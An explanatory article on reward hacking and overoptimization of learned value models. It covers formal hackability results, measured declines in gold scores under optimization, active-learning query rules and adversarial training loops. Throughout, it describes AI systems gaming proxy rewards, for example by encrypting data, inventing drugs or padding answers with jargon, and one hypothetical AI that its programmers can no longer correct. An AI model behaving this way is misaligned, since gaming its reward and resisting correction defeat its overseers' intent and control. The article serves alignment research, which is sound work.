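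A second example comes from a talk at a 2009 conference, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for improving how well it could compress its sensory data. He expected this to motivate science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, replied that the AI would earn more reward by building a device that encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, and then become easy to compress.

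A person could write the rules for smiles and compression in a sentence. A value model trained on thousands of judgments is far more detailed, and learned models can capture concepts that nobody knows how to define, as image generators do when they produce realistic human faces. But a generator is supposed to produce typical faces, while an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, which may not be typical of the data. The article argues that even when a model has learned a complicated value function, we should still worry about where its maximum lies.

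Testing might miss the problem because the system may have fewer options during development, and the good option may really score highest among them. A worse option that scores higher becomes available only once the system is more capable. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which optimizing a proxy goes wrong, so these examples show that it can happen, but not how often.

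### Value models that cannot be hacked

Researchers use several overlapping terms for such failures. Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing a learned proxy so much that performance on the true objective gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, and gives the first formal definition of when this is possible.

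Their definition compares policies. Write V(π) for the expected true value of policy π and S(π) for its expected score. The value model is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies such that

V(π₁) < V(π₂) and S(π₁) > S(π₂)

The model is hackable if switching from one policy to another in the set can raise the score while lowering the true value. If no switch does this, the model is unhackable, and optimizing the score within that set cannot lower the true value. An unhackable model may still give the same score to two policies that differ in value.

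A value model can rank every individual future correctly and still rank gambles over those futures incorrectly. Suppose futures A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the model scores them at 10, 4 and 0, which keeps them in the right order. A policy that leads to A 45% of the time and to C otherwise has an expected value and an expected score of 4.5. The model ranks this gamble above B, which it scores at 4, although B is worth 5.

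Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may use any policy, including those that act at random, the only unhackable models are those that rank all policies exactly as the true value function does and those that give every policy the same score. The result still holds if the system may use only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, unhackable models that are neither perfect nor useless always exist. The proof gradually changes the true reward function into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. The first pair to reverse must be tied just before it does. At that point the function no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it has not reversed any ranking.

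The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less than a set with a lower one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (worth 1 point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2 points). Leaving things out is safe when all the omitted things together matter less than any single thing included.

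This result applies to the thirty-question world if the optimizer must pick one future outright, because the number of futures is finite. A value model could safely ignore the colour of official buildings but not emigration, because leaving out emigration hides a larger difference than most of those the model includes. The theorem shows that a safe, imperfect model exists for any true value function, but collecting answers from raters may not produce it.

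This standard is strict because a single reversed pair makes a model hackable, even if the optimizer never encounters that pair. In the gamble above, the mistake loses half a point. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable model is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. They still conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking it before anyone relies on it.

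We can also ask for a guarantee that allows small losses. Suppose every future has a probability of at least p in the training data, and the value model's average error on those data is ε. The errors on any two futures then add up to at most ε/p. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring future loses at most the error on that future plus the error on the best one, so its loss is at most ε/p. For a fixed way of sampling futures, a small enough average error therefore keeps the loss within whatever tolerance we set above zero.

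In a large space, a model's average error can't feasibly be made small enough to limit the optimizer's loss. If the training data are spread evenly over the 1.07 billion futures, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points requires an average error below a hundred-millionth of a point. However low an average error a project achieves, some sampling distribution would make a disastrous future so rare that the model could misjudge it by 100 points and still have that average error.

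### What the optimizer can reach

A weak optimizer may never find the futures that the value model overrates. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as before. If a system produces some disastrous plan once in a million tries, choosing the best of eight raises the plan's probability to at most eight in a million, however highly the value model scores it.

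Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each training step starts from the behaviour that the previous step produced. A behaviour that was one in a million at first can become one in a thousand and later the usual result. A KL penalty limits this drift, but a system can change in important ways while its KL divergence stays small.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a language model during training on legal reasoning with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a test of only 84 cases fell from 50% to 33% (42 correct answers to 28). The KL divergence was still only about 0.007. On a larger set of 320 cases, accuracy was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. By then the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

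Rashidinejad and Tian prove that some methods designed to keep a system near its starting point can still fail on their three-option problem, even though the best policy is not far from that point. The failure can occur if the bad option appears in only one comparison and happens to win it. This can happen with a dataset of any size, because some options may still be rare.

They also prove that the opposite mistake can happen. If a good option appears rarely in the data and loses by chance, training can steer a system away from it, even when the system already behaved as well as it could. Optimizing on sparse data can therefore make a system worse without finding anything overrated. Testing only the highest-scoring futures would not reveal this, because the good option would no longer be among them.

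Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires either restricting the set of policies or limiting how hard the system optimizes. A later section covers ways to do this.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Testing whether optimization goes too far requires measuring true quality at every stage, which is expensive if people have to do it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller value models on most of them, and then optimized a version of the language model GPT-3 against the smaller models. The gold model could score the results at any point.

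The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. The team fitted a formula to each kind of optimizer. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, and α and β for two constants that depend on the value model. The gain in gold score is then

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit disappears. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α / (2β), and going twice that far would cancel the whole gain. The team derived this formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

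Larger value models and more data both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the value models were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

If independent noise of the kind in the formula were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the smaller model's score. Because it fell, the errors must have been larger, or more often upward, in the outputs that optimization favoured. This evidence is limited, though, because the gold model was a stand-in for people and the outputs were short answers to instructions.

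*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an example from the far end of such a curve. A heavily optimized model was asked for a company that gives back to the community. Its answer never named one and drifted into repeating that companies should ensure compliance, integrity, trust and credibility. The value model scored the answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. Nobody would write such an answer, so human raters are unlikely to have judged one before an optimizer produced it.

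Experiments on newer models have found the same pattern. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. A language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger language model from another company graded the trained models' answers to a different set of questions, and these grades served as the gold score.

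On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is always too generous or too harsh would shift its whole curve, which could not make the two curves diverge. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change as the answers change. The training judge was a language model following instructions rather than a value model fitted to people's answers, so the result concerns imperfect scoring in general.

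According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, which skip the value model, deteriorate in a similar way when the system moves far from its starting point.

The gold score does not always fall, however. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama language models with one to two billion parameters against learned value models. They put the value model's score and the gold score on the same scale, then measured what share of each gain in the value model's score had no matching gain in the gold score. If the value model's score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, the share is 50%. After 600 steps, the share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off but fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

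This is the best recent evidence that overrating need not be harmful, but it is an average over ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues also asked about 300 studies, laws, novels, towns and other things that don't exist, a kind of question that rarely appears in their training prompts. The value model built on Qwen tended to score invented details higher than admissions of uncertainty. Systems trained to score highly on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training.

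The value model built on Llama rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Systems trained against it made up much less, but they also stopped answering ordinary factual questions. One system's accuracy on those questions fell from 35% before training to 2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues drew the comparisons for both value models from the same pool, but used fewer for the Qwen model so that both would be about 80% accurate on new pairs. The developers therefore could not have predicted from the usual accuracy test which of the two failures to expect.

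The optimizer did not exploit every weakness. Neither value model could detect when an answer agreed with a mistake in the user's question, though the gold models scored such answers much lower. But the frequency of these answers hardly changed during training, because agreeing with the mistake did not earn a higher score than correcting it.

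## Choosing the futures the model is least sure about

Active learning tries to find the futures that a value model overrates before an optimizer does, so that the project can ask raters about them. It estimates how uncertain the model is about each candidate query and asks the most uncertain ones. This can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, but it can miss futures that the model confidently overrates.

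### Four models and three futures

Suppose a project trains an ensemble of four value models on the same answers, each from a different random starting point. Raters can compare any candidate future with a reference future in which life stays much as it is today, and each model predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the candidate. All four models give future A a probability of 0.5. Two models give future B 0.9, and the other two give it 0.1. All four give future C 0.95.

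Uncertainty sampling picks the query whose answer is hardest to predict. A common measure of this is entropy. If p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the candidate, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. The four predictions average 0.5 on both A and B, so uncertainty sampling ranks A and B equally and puts C last.

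Asking about A would probably waste a query. All four models agree that it could go either way, so another answer is like another toss of a coin that everyone already believes to be fair. On B the models contradict each other, and an answer would count against two of them. Mutual information captures this difference:

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which model was right.

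| Future | Four predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

To see what 0.53 bits means, suppose a rater prefers B to the reference future. The two models that predicted 0.9 are now nine times as likely to be right as the two that predicted 0.1. Our uncertainty about which pair is right falls from 1 bit (even odds) to 0.47 bits (90% against 10%), a drop of 0.53. A second rater who also prefers B would raise the odds in favor of the first pair to 81 to 1.

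Researchers usually call this rule BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The ensemble rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 is related but simpler, and measures only how far apart the predictions are. The two rules can rank queries differently, because the same gap between predictions gives more information when they are near 0 or 1. If two models predict 0.4 and two predict 0.6, the result is 0.03 bits, compared with 0.09 bits if two predict 0.79 and two predict 0.99.

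### When all the models are wrong together

Suppose that people in future C are rich and healthy, but live under universal monitoring and can neither vote nor emigrate. Only 5% of raters would prefer it to the reference future. The four models learned about monitoring from futures whose citizens could vote or leave, where raters considered it a mild drawback. All four models add up the value of each feature, so they make the same mistake of overrating C.

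C scores zero under mutual information and any other rule based on disagreement. Uncertainty sampling ranks it last, but an optimizer would rank it near the top.

Yet C is the most useful of the three futures to ask about. Mutual information, as calculated here, measures only what an answer would reveal about which of the four existing models is right. Because they all made the same prediction, no answer can favour one over another. But engineers retrain the models after collecting answers, and surprising answers cause larger adjustments. A rejection of C would adjust all four models 19 times as much as an acceptance would (0.95 / 0.05). It would also be evidence that all four are wrong, but the calculation counts it only as a one-in-twenty chance event.

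A larger ensemble might include a model that predicts the rejection. If a tenth of the value functions that fit the data reject C, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that four independent draws include none of them, and a 12% chance that twenty draws include none. Real ensembles are less varied than independent draws, because their members learn from the same answers and usually share most of their parts.

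The ensemble's members share parts because training several large language models separately would be expensive. Melo and colleagues train small networks, with a few million parameters each, on top of a single language model that they leave unchanged. This let them use language models with up to 140 billion parameters on one graphics processor. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a similar arrangement. Cercola and colleagues use a Laplace approximation instead of an ensemble. It represents the plausible parameter values as a bell curve centred on the fitted ones, and the curve is narrow in directions where a small change would make the model fit the answers much worse. They apply it only to the model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters.

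All these methods measure doubt about how to use the language model's features, but they capture little doubt about the features themselves. If those features do not distinguish a good life from drugged contentment, every member of the ensemble will miss the difference. Using separate language models may not be enough to fix this, since the two value models that Wang and colleagues built on Qwen and Llama both failed to detect answers that agreed with a user's mistake.

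### Choosing comparisons that pin down the weights

Instead of measuring disagreement, a designer can calculate how precisely a set of comparisons would determine the value model's weights. Statisticians developed this approach for planning experiments, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to value models for chatbots. Suppose the score of a future is a weighted sum of its features. Write Δ for the list of differences between the features of two futures, and p for the predicted probability that a rater prefers one of them. The comparison's contribution to what statisticians call the Fisher information is

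p (1 − p) × Δ Δᵀ

where Δ Δᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of differences. With a single feature, this is just p(1 − p)Δ². Quadrupling the total information halves the standard error of the estimated weight.

D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons that gives the summed table the largest determinant. For example, suppose two features matter, income and freedom to emigrate, and p is 0.5 for every comparison. Two comparisons that each change only income, by one unit, give 0.5 units of information about the weight of income and none about the weight of emigration, so the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If one of them instead changes only emigration, by one unit, they give 0.25 units about each weight, and the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. Maximizing the determinant therefore favours comparisons that give information about the weights that are least well known.

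The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.05 at odds of 95 to 5, which discourages comparisons whose outcome the model can already predict. Shen and colleagues compare these to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player. But two futures in a near tie may also be almost identical, which makes Δ tiny. With one feature and no limit on how far apart the futures can be, the information peaks when the model gives the better future a 92% chance of winning. So D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling can disagree sharply about which comparison to make next.

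D-optimal design is more closely related to mutual information. Shen and colleagues explain that if our uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution, its entropy depends on the logarithm of the determinant. Minimizing the entropy is then the same as maximizing the total information, including that from earlier comparisons.

The method also depends heavily on having the right kind of model. Suppose one feature is how much income a government redistributes, on a scale from 0 to 10, and people like the middle best and dislike both ends equally. But in the model, value can only rise or fall steadily along the scale. Comparing 0 with 10 gives the largest possible difference, and raters split evenly, so this comparison provides 10² × 0.25 = 25 units of information, the most any comparison can. The fitted weight stays close to zero, so the rule picks the same comparison again. The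 weight's standard error keeps shrinking, but the model still scores every level of redistribution as equally good. One comparison between 0 and 5 would probably have exposed the mistake.

### Answers that would change the choice

An answer can be informative without making any difference to what people do. Decision theorists therefore calculate the value of information:

value of a query = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

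Suppose a developer must choose between a cautious plan and a bold one, and two value functions fit the existing answers equally well. Under one function, the cautious plan is worth 10 and the bold plan 12. Under the other, they are worth 8 and −50. On average the cautious plan is worth 9 and the bold plan −19, so the developer should choose the cautious plan. An infallible answer about which function is right would lead the developer to switch to the bold plan half the time and gain 2 points, so the answer is worth 1 point on average.

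If answers are wrong 10% of the time, a single query is worth nothing, because the developer would choose the cautious plan whatever the answer. An answer that supports the bold plan raises the probability of the function that favours it to 90%. The bold plan is then worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 50 = 5.8, compared with 9.8 for the cautious plan. Yet the answer provides the same 0.53 bits as the one about future B.

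Two queries together do have value. If both answers support the bold plan, the odds in its favour are 81 to 1 and the plan is worth about 11.2, compared with 10.0 for the cautious plan. This happens 41% of the time, so the pair of queries is worth about half a point. A rule that looks only one query ahead would never detect this gain, because the first query appears to have no value on its own.

Calculating the value of information also requires a list of the available choices, and an optimizer that searches a billion futures has too many to list. Ellis and colleagues' method of seeking agreement on rankings is a practical compromise. The calculation also uses the model's own probabilities, so it has the same problem with future C. If all four models rate C as an excellent choice with high confidence, no answer to which they assign much probability would change the decision.

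### Clear winners and near ties

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that D-optimal design and similar methods use queries on comparisons that are already settled. The paper works with a confidence interval for the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose the estimated difference for one pair is 3, with a margin of 2. The interval runs from 1 to 5, so there is little doubt about which answer raters prefer. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and either answer could be better. A rule that chooses the pair with the widest interval would ask about the first pair, even though it is already settled.

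The paper's simpler method instead picks the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = margin − |estimated difference|

This is −1 for the settled pair and 0.3 for the open one. The method prioritizes wide intervals, as D-optimal design does, and near ties, as uncertainty sampling does. Under the paper's assumptions, it can need far fewer queries when only a few comparisons are close, because it stops asking about an easy comparison once the winner is clear.

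This method aims to predict the winner of every pair correctly, which suits the usual accuracy tests but suits an optimizer less well. A near tie takes many answers to settle and matters little to anyone choosing between the two futures. If their scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better one a 52.5% chance of winning, and it would take about 1,600 answers for the observed share to be two standard errors above half. Someone who picked the worse future by mistake would lose only 0.1 points. By contrast, when a pair already has a clear winner, it may matter a great deal whether its advantage is 1 or 5, for example if a plan offers a gamble between those futures and a third.

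### Tests on language models

Early results were poor. In 2017, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement hurt performance on some of the robot and Atari tasks. Melo and colleagues report that when Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried BALD with language models in 2022, it did no better than random choice.

Melo and colleagues attribute this to two problems. Approximate methods estimate a large model's uncertainty poorly, and BALD scores each query as though the model would be retrained before the next one. But in practice, developers collect answers in large batches. If the model is unsure about one topic, the batch fills up with similar questions, and answers after the first few add little. Only about 70% of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct.

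Their method, BAL-PM, selects the query with the highest value of

mutual information + β × entropy of the selected prompts

Here the entropy measures how widely the selected prompts spread through the language model's feature space, and the constant β sets how much weight that spread gets. The method estimates the spread from the distance between each prompt and its neighbours, and updates the estimate after every selection. Choosing one prompt therefore makes similar prompts less likely to be chosen for the rest of the batch.

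The test of BAL-PM used about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. People had already made these comparisons, so selecting a query revealed an existing answer. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer answers than random choice to reach the same performance on new Reddit comparisons, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. Plain BALD again did no better than random choice on the Reddit comparisons, but it helped on the news summaries.

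These savings concern average predictive accuracy, measured by log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the raters' actual answers. A model that always predicted 50% would score −0.69, and the models in the Reddit test scored about −0.62. No model could have done much better, because raters often disagree. If every question split raters 70 to 30, even perfect predictions would score −0.61. So the method needed a third fewer answers to reach a small improvement over guessing. The team left optimizing a chatbot against the resulting value models to future work.

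Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The preference labels came from existing reward models instead of people. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts at random, each with ten answers. Ten answers to each prompt form 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible comparisons, from which each rule selected between 125 and 1,000. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, whether or not it accounted for earlier comparisons. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts improved every rule, and uncertainty sampling most of all.

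They measured how well the value model ranked 500 answers to each of 2,000 new prompts, and the quality of the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The second measure does test the model under optimization, but selecting the best of 500 answers would reveal little about failures that the original system produces once in a million tries.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* tested its rule against five others, including D-optimal design, on similar data from the AI company Anthropic. A small model with fixed features learned from batches of 50 answers, and the team repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits of the data. The new rule gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The new rule's lead was less certain when each value model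 had to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. A strong optimizer would also search through far more than eight responses.

The comparisons that produce the most accurate value model can differ from those that produce the best chatbot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models and used different rules to choose which two to compare. A large language model rated each answer's truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The paper then used each set of comparisons to train a value model, tested on a benchmark called RewardBench 2, and separately to train a chatbot directly with DPO, tested on four other benchmarks. The table gives the gain over the same starting model, on a scale from 0 to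 1.

| Selection rule | Which two answers it compares | Value model's gain | Chatbot's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain result | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that may each be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |
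| DeltaQwen | The answers of one large and one small model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, improved the value model slightly more than random choice did. The difference, 0.019, is just below the 0.02 the team treats as meaningful. For the chatbot, InfoMax was clearly worse than random choice. Double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted for training reward models in 2024, did worse than random choice on both measures. It draws two plausible sets of scores at random from the model's uncertainty and picks the best answer under each. As a result, it often compared two strong answers, from which the models learned little.

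DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better by looking for large gaps in quality. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones. The value models gained less from careful selection, needing about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the complete original dataset. Random choice did fairly well for value models, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* takes as a sign that variety matters more for them than large gaps do. Results from DeltaQwen, which always compares the same two models' answers, support this: it produced the best chatbot and by far the worst value model.

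A chatbot trained directly on comparisons does not search for the highest score from a separate value model, so the DPO results don't show whether a better choice of queries would prevent the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The best-of-500 results come closest to testing that, but they relied on AI raters and a fairly weak optimizer. The BAL-PM results used human answers but involved no optimization.

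The experiments also differ in what the selection rules could choose. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, every rule used the same prompts and chose only between answers. Shen and colleagues drew their prompts at random before applying any rule. For a model of possible futures, the equivalent would be fixing the topics in advance and choosing only which two futures to compare within each one. If no topic concerned political rights, no selection rule could add questions about them. BAL-PM could choose between prompts, and its largest saving was on material unlike its training data. This is some evidence that combining uncertainty with variety can help cover neglected areas.

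### When people have no settled answer

All these rules assume that a fixed value function underlies the answers and that raters' mistakes are independent. Most of the experiments used AI systems to answer the queries, and an AI judge can be far more consistent than a group of people. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60% to 75% between human raters, even for everyday texts such as summaries. Agreement could well be lower for questions about how much freedom people should give up for safety in the next century.

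Independent mistakes are manageable. Suppose researchers want to know how much monitoring a rater will accept, on a scale with 1,023 levels. The most efficient method is to ask repeatedly about the middle of the remaining range, which finds the rater's limit in ten questions if every answer is right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and a single mistake can make the estimate far too high or too low. Say the rater's true limit is 300, but they accidentally accept level 512. Every later question is about a level above 512, the rater truthfully rejects them all, and the method gives 512 as the limit.

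A method that allows for a 10% error rate would detect the problem. Each of the 512 lower limits that had been ruled out would fit the answers if just one answer were a mistake. The limit of 512 requires no mistakes, but if every limit was equally likely at the start, the lower limits together have a probability of about 98%. The method would therefore return to questions about lower levels.

Allowing for independent errors does not help if the rater's standard changes. Suppose the same rater has just read a scenario about a terrorist attack and will accept monitoring up to level 600 for the rest of the session. All ten answers are consistent with a limit of 600, and nothing in them indicates that the rater would have said 300 the day before. More questions in the same session would only make the model more confident in that limit.

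Active selection can make such effects worse because it uses each answer to choose the next question, so the order is no longer random. A harsh answer about monitoring may lead to more questions about monitoring, which keep the subject in the rater's mind and may produce further harsh answers. A random order would spread the same effect across many topics, where it would partly cancel out.

Rules that select near ties also select the questions whose answers are most likely to change. Suppose a person's sense of the difference between two futures drifts by half a point in either direction from day to day. If the difference is normally 3, the probability that they choose the better future varies only between 92% and 97%. If the two futures are normally tied, the probability that they choose a particular one varies between 38% and 62%. A value model trained mostly on near ties may therefore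 reflect a good deal of the day-to-day variation in its raters' moods.

People can also disagree for good reasons. All four models gave future A a probability of 0.5, but this could mean that every rater is torn about it, or that half of them would love to live there and the other half would be horrified. Mutual information is zero either way. Another anonymous answer would not distinguish these cases, but asking the same people about A twice could. If every rater is torn, their two answers will match only about half the time, whereas raters with firm opposing views will each give nearly the same answer both times.

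A model can account for differences between raters by giving each one a reliability β. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then the logistic function of β × (s(A) − s(B)). When the scores differ by 1, a rater with β = 3 picks the higher-scoring future 95% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. When the scores are nearly equal, an answer from a rater with β = 3 provides nine times as much information about them as one from a rater with β = 1, because the information grows with the square of β. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose both the comparison and the person to ask.

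For moral questions, that efficiency could be harmful. Suppose 80% of raters think that people must be free to emigrate, and 20% sincerely believe that a society may forbid it. A model with one value function for everyone will fit the majority and treat the minority's answers as errors. The minority raters' estimated reliability then falls, so they stop being asked if the acquisition rule favors reliable raters. Liu and colleagues say that researchers first have to decide what they want to estimate, such as an average of everyone's values, the values of each group, or a compromise that protects against the worst case. An acquisition rule can't make that decision, but it can determine whose answers the model receives without researchers noticing.

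Two checks can reveal these problems. Raters can answer some questions twice, several weeks apart. If the model assumes that each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, the two answers should match 82% of the time, and a much lower rate suggests that the model assumes too little noise. Giving different raters the same questions in different orders would show whether the order changes the answers.

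A project can also choose some of its queries at random. Unlike a disagreement rule, this can expose shared errors such as the one about future C. But a few hundred random queries would probably miss an error that affects only one candidate in a thousand. Finding an error that rare requires searching specifically for the model's mistakes.

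## Searching for futures the model rates wrongly

The kind of optimizer that makes a value model's mistakes dangerous can also find them while they are still harmless. Engineers run it against the current value model as a rehearsal, and ask people about the futures it finds before anyone acts on them. Researchers call this adversarial training, because one program attacks another, which then learns from the attack. It is a loop:

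1. Train a value model on the judgments collected so far.
2. Run an optimizer against it and keep the futures that score highest.
3. Show those futures to raters, for example next to an ordinary one.
4. Add the raters' answers to the data and retrain the value model.
5. Repeat until the search stops finding futures that raters reject.

### Asking about the highest and lowest scores

Unlike uncertainty sampling, this loop can expose confident errors, such as the inflated score that all four value models gave future C in the earlier example. A search for high scores finds C whether or not the models agree. A rater will then almost certainly reject C, and retraining lowers its score and those of futures the model treats as similar.

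Sometimes the highest-scoring future really is good, and the model learns little from the raters' answers. Those answers are still useful, because without them the optimizer would have chosen this future unchecked. A bigger problem is that the hundred highest-scoring futures may be nearly identical, so it is better to take a few from each of several groups, as quality-diversity search does.

Searching for the lowest scores also helps, because it can find the good futures that Rashidinejad and Tian worry about, which lose their few comparisons by chance. Most of the lowest-scoring futures really will be terrible, so the search works better when it is limited, for example to futures in which everyone is healthy and well off. If most of the judged futures without paid work were poor ones, this search might find a comfortable society in which nobody needs a job, and raters could then correct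 its score.

Low-scoring futures are useful even when the model is right that they are terrible. As a system improves, it produces fewer bad outcomes, so raters who see only its best work give the value model few examples of catastrophe. Descriptions and simulations can supply those examples without anyone living through one. ReQueST, which the next section covers, generates both high-scoring and low-scoring futures to ask about.

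### A thousand groups of overrated futures

The number of rounds depends on how far each correction generalizes. Suppose a value model overrates 1,000 separate groups of futures. In one group, the authorities drug the water supply. In another, they punish anyone who complains. Each round finds the highest-scoring group, and raters reject an example from it. If retraining fixes only that group, the loop takes 1,000 rounds. If each retraining fixes half of the remaining groups, the loop takes about ten rounds, because 1,000 / 2^10 is about 1. If each fixes a tenth of the remaining groups, it takes about 66.

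The optimizer can choose a good future while the model still overrates some groups. If only 200 groups score higher than the best genuinely good future, the optimizer will choose that future after at most 200 rounds, even though the model still overrates the other 800. But if that future later turns out to be impossible, the next-highest score may belong to one of those 800 groups.

Retraining could also create new errors. If each correction fixes one group but has a 90% chance of creating another, the number of groups falls on average by one every ten rounds, and the loop takes about 10,000 rounds.

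### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect slow progress. When designers forbid a high-scoring plan, the best remaining plan may be a very similar one that barely avoids the prohibition.

In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. The AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving them heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for administering heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every known drug, so it plans to invent a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer the drugs, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each fix seems to work until the AI becomes more capable and has more options. Eventually the programmers can no longer change its goal, and it finds a way to alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

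The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for anything that satisfies some criterion, so that when one plan is blocked, a similar plan may satisfy it too. There must be too many options for anyone to list all the similar plans. We could check every square in tic-tac-toe, but not every way of drugging a population. And the system must lack a complete definition of what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches to recognize a win, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly. All three conditions are likely to hold for an optimizer that searches whole futures using a learned value model.

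The argument has some historical support. A comment on the LessWrong post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, his program for designing fleets in a naval war game. Eurisko found that damaged warships could swap places with fuel ships at the rear, and the tournament directors changed the rules to make the swap slower. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One new design had a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

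As a remedy, the post suggests having the system learn the general rule behind its corrections. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one. Instead of needing a separate ban for each color, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases. Retraining a value model on rejected futures is an attempt to teach it such general rules, so a correction can be broader than a penalty for heroin.

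The model may still infer the wrong rule from such examples. The post leaves open whether a system could generalize from them to a very different restriction, such as not imprisoning small children. One commenter argues that learning works well if the intended rule is simpler than the narrow one, as "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". It fails if an unintended rule is even simpler. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be to get the button pressed. Arbital also suggests that examples may not be enough. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated, and the set of futures that people would regard as bad is probably even more complicated.

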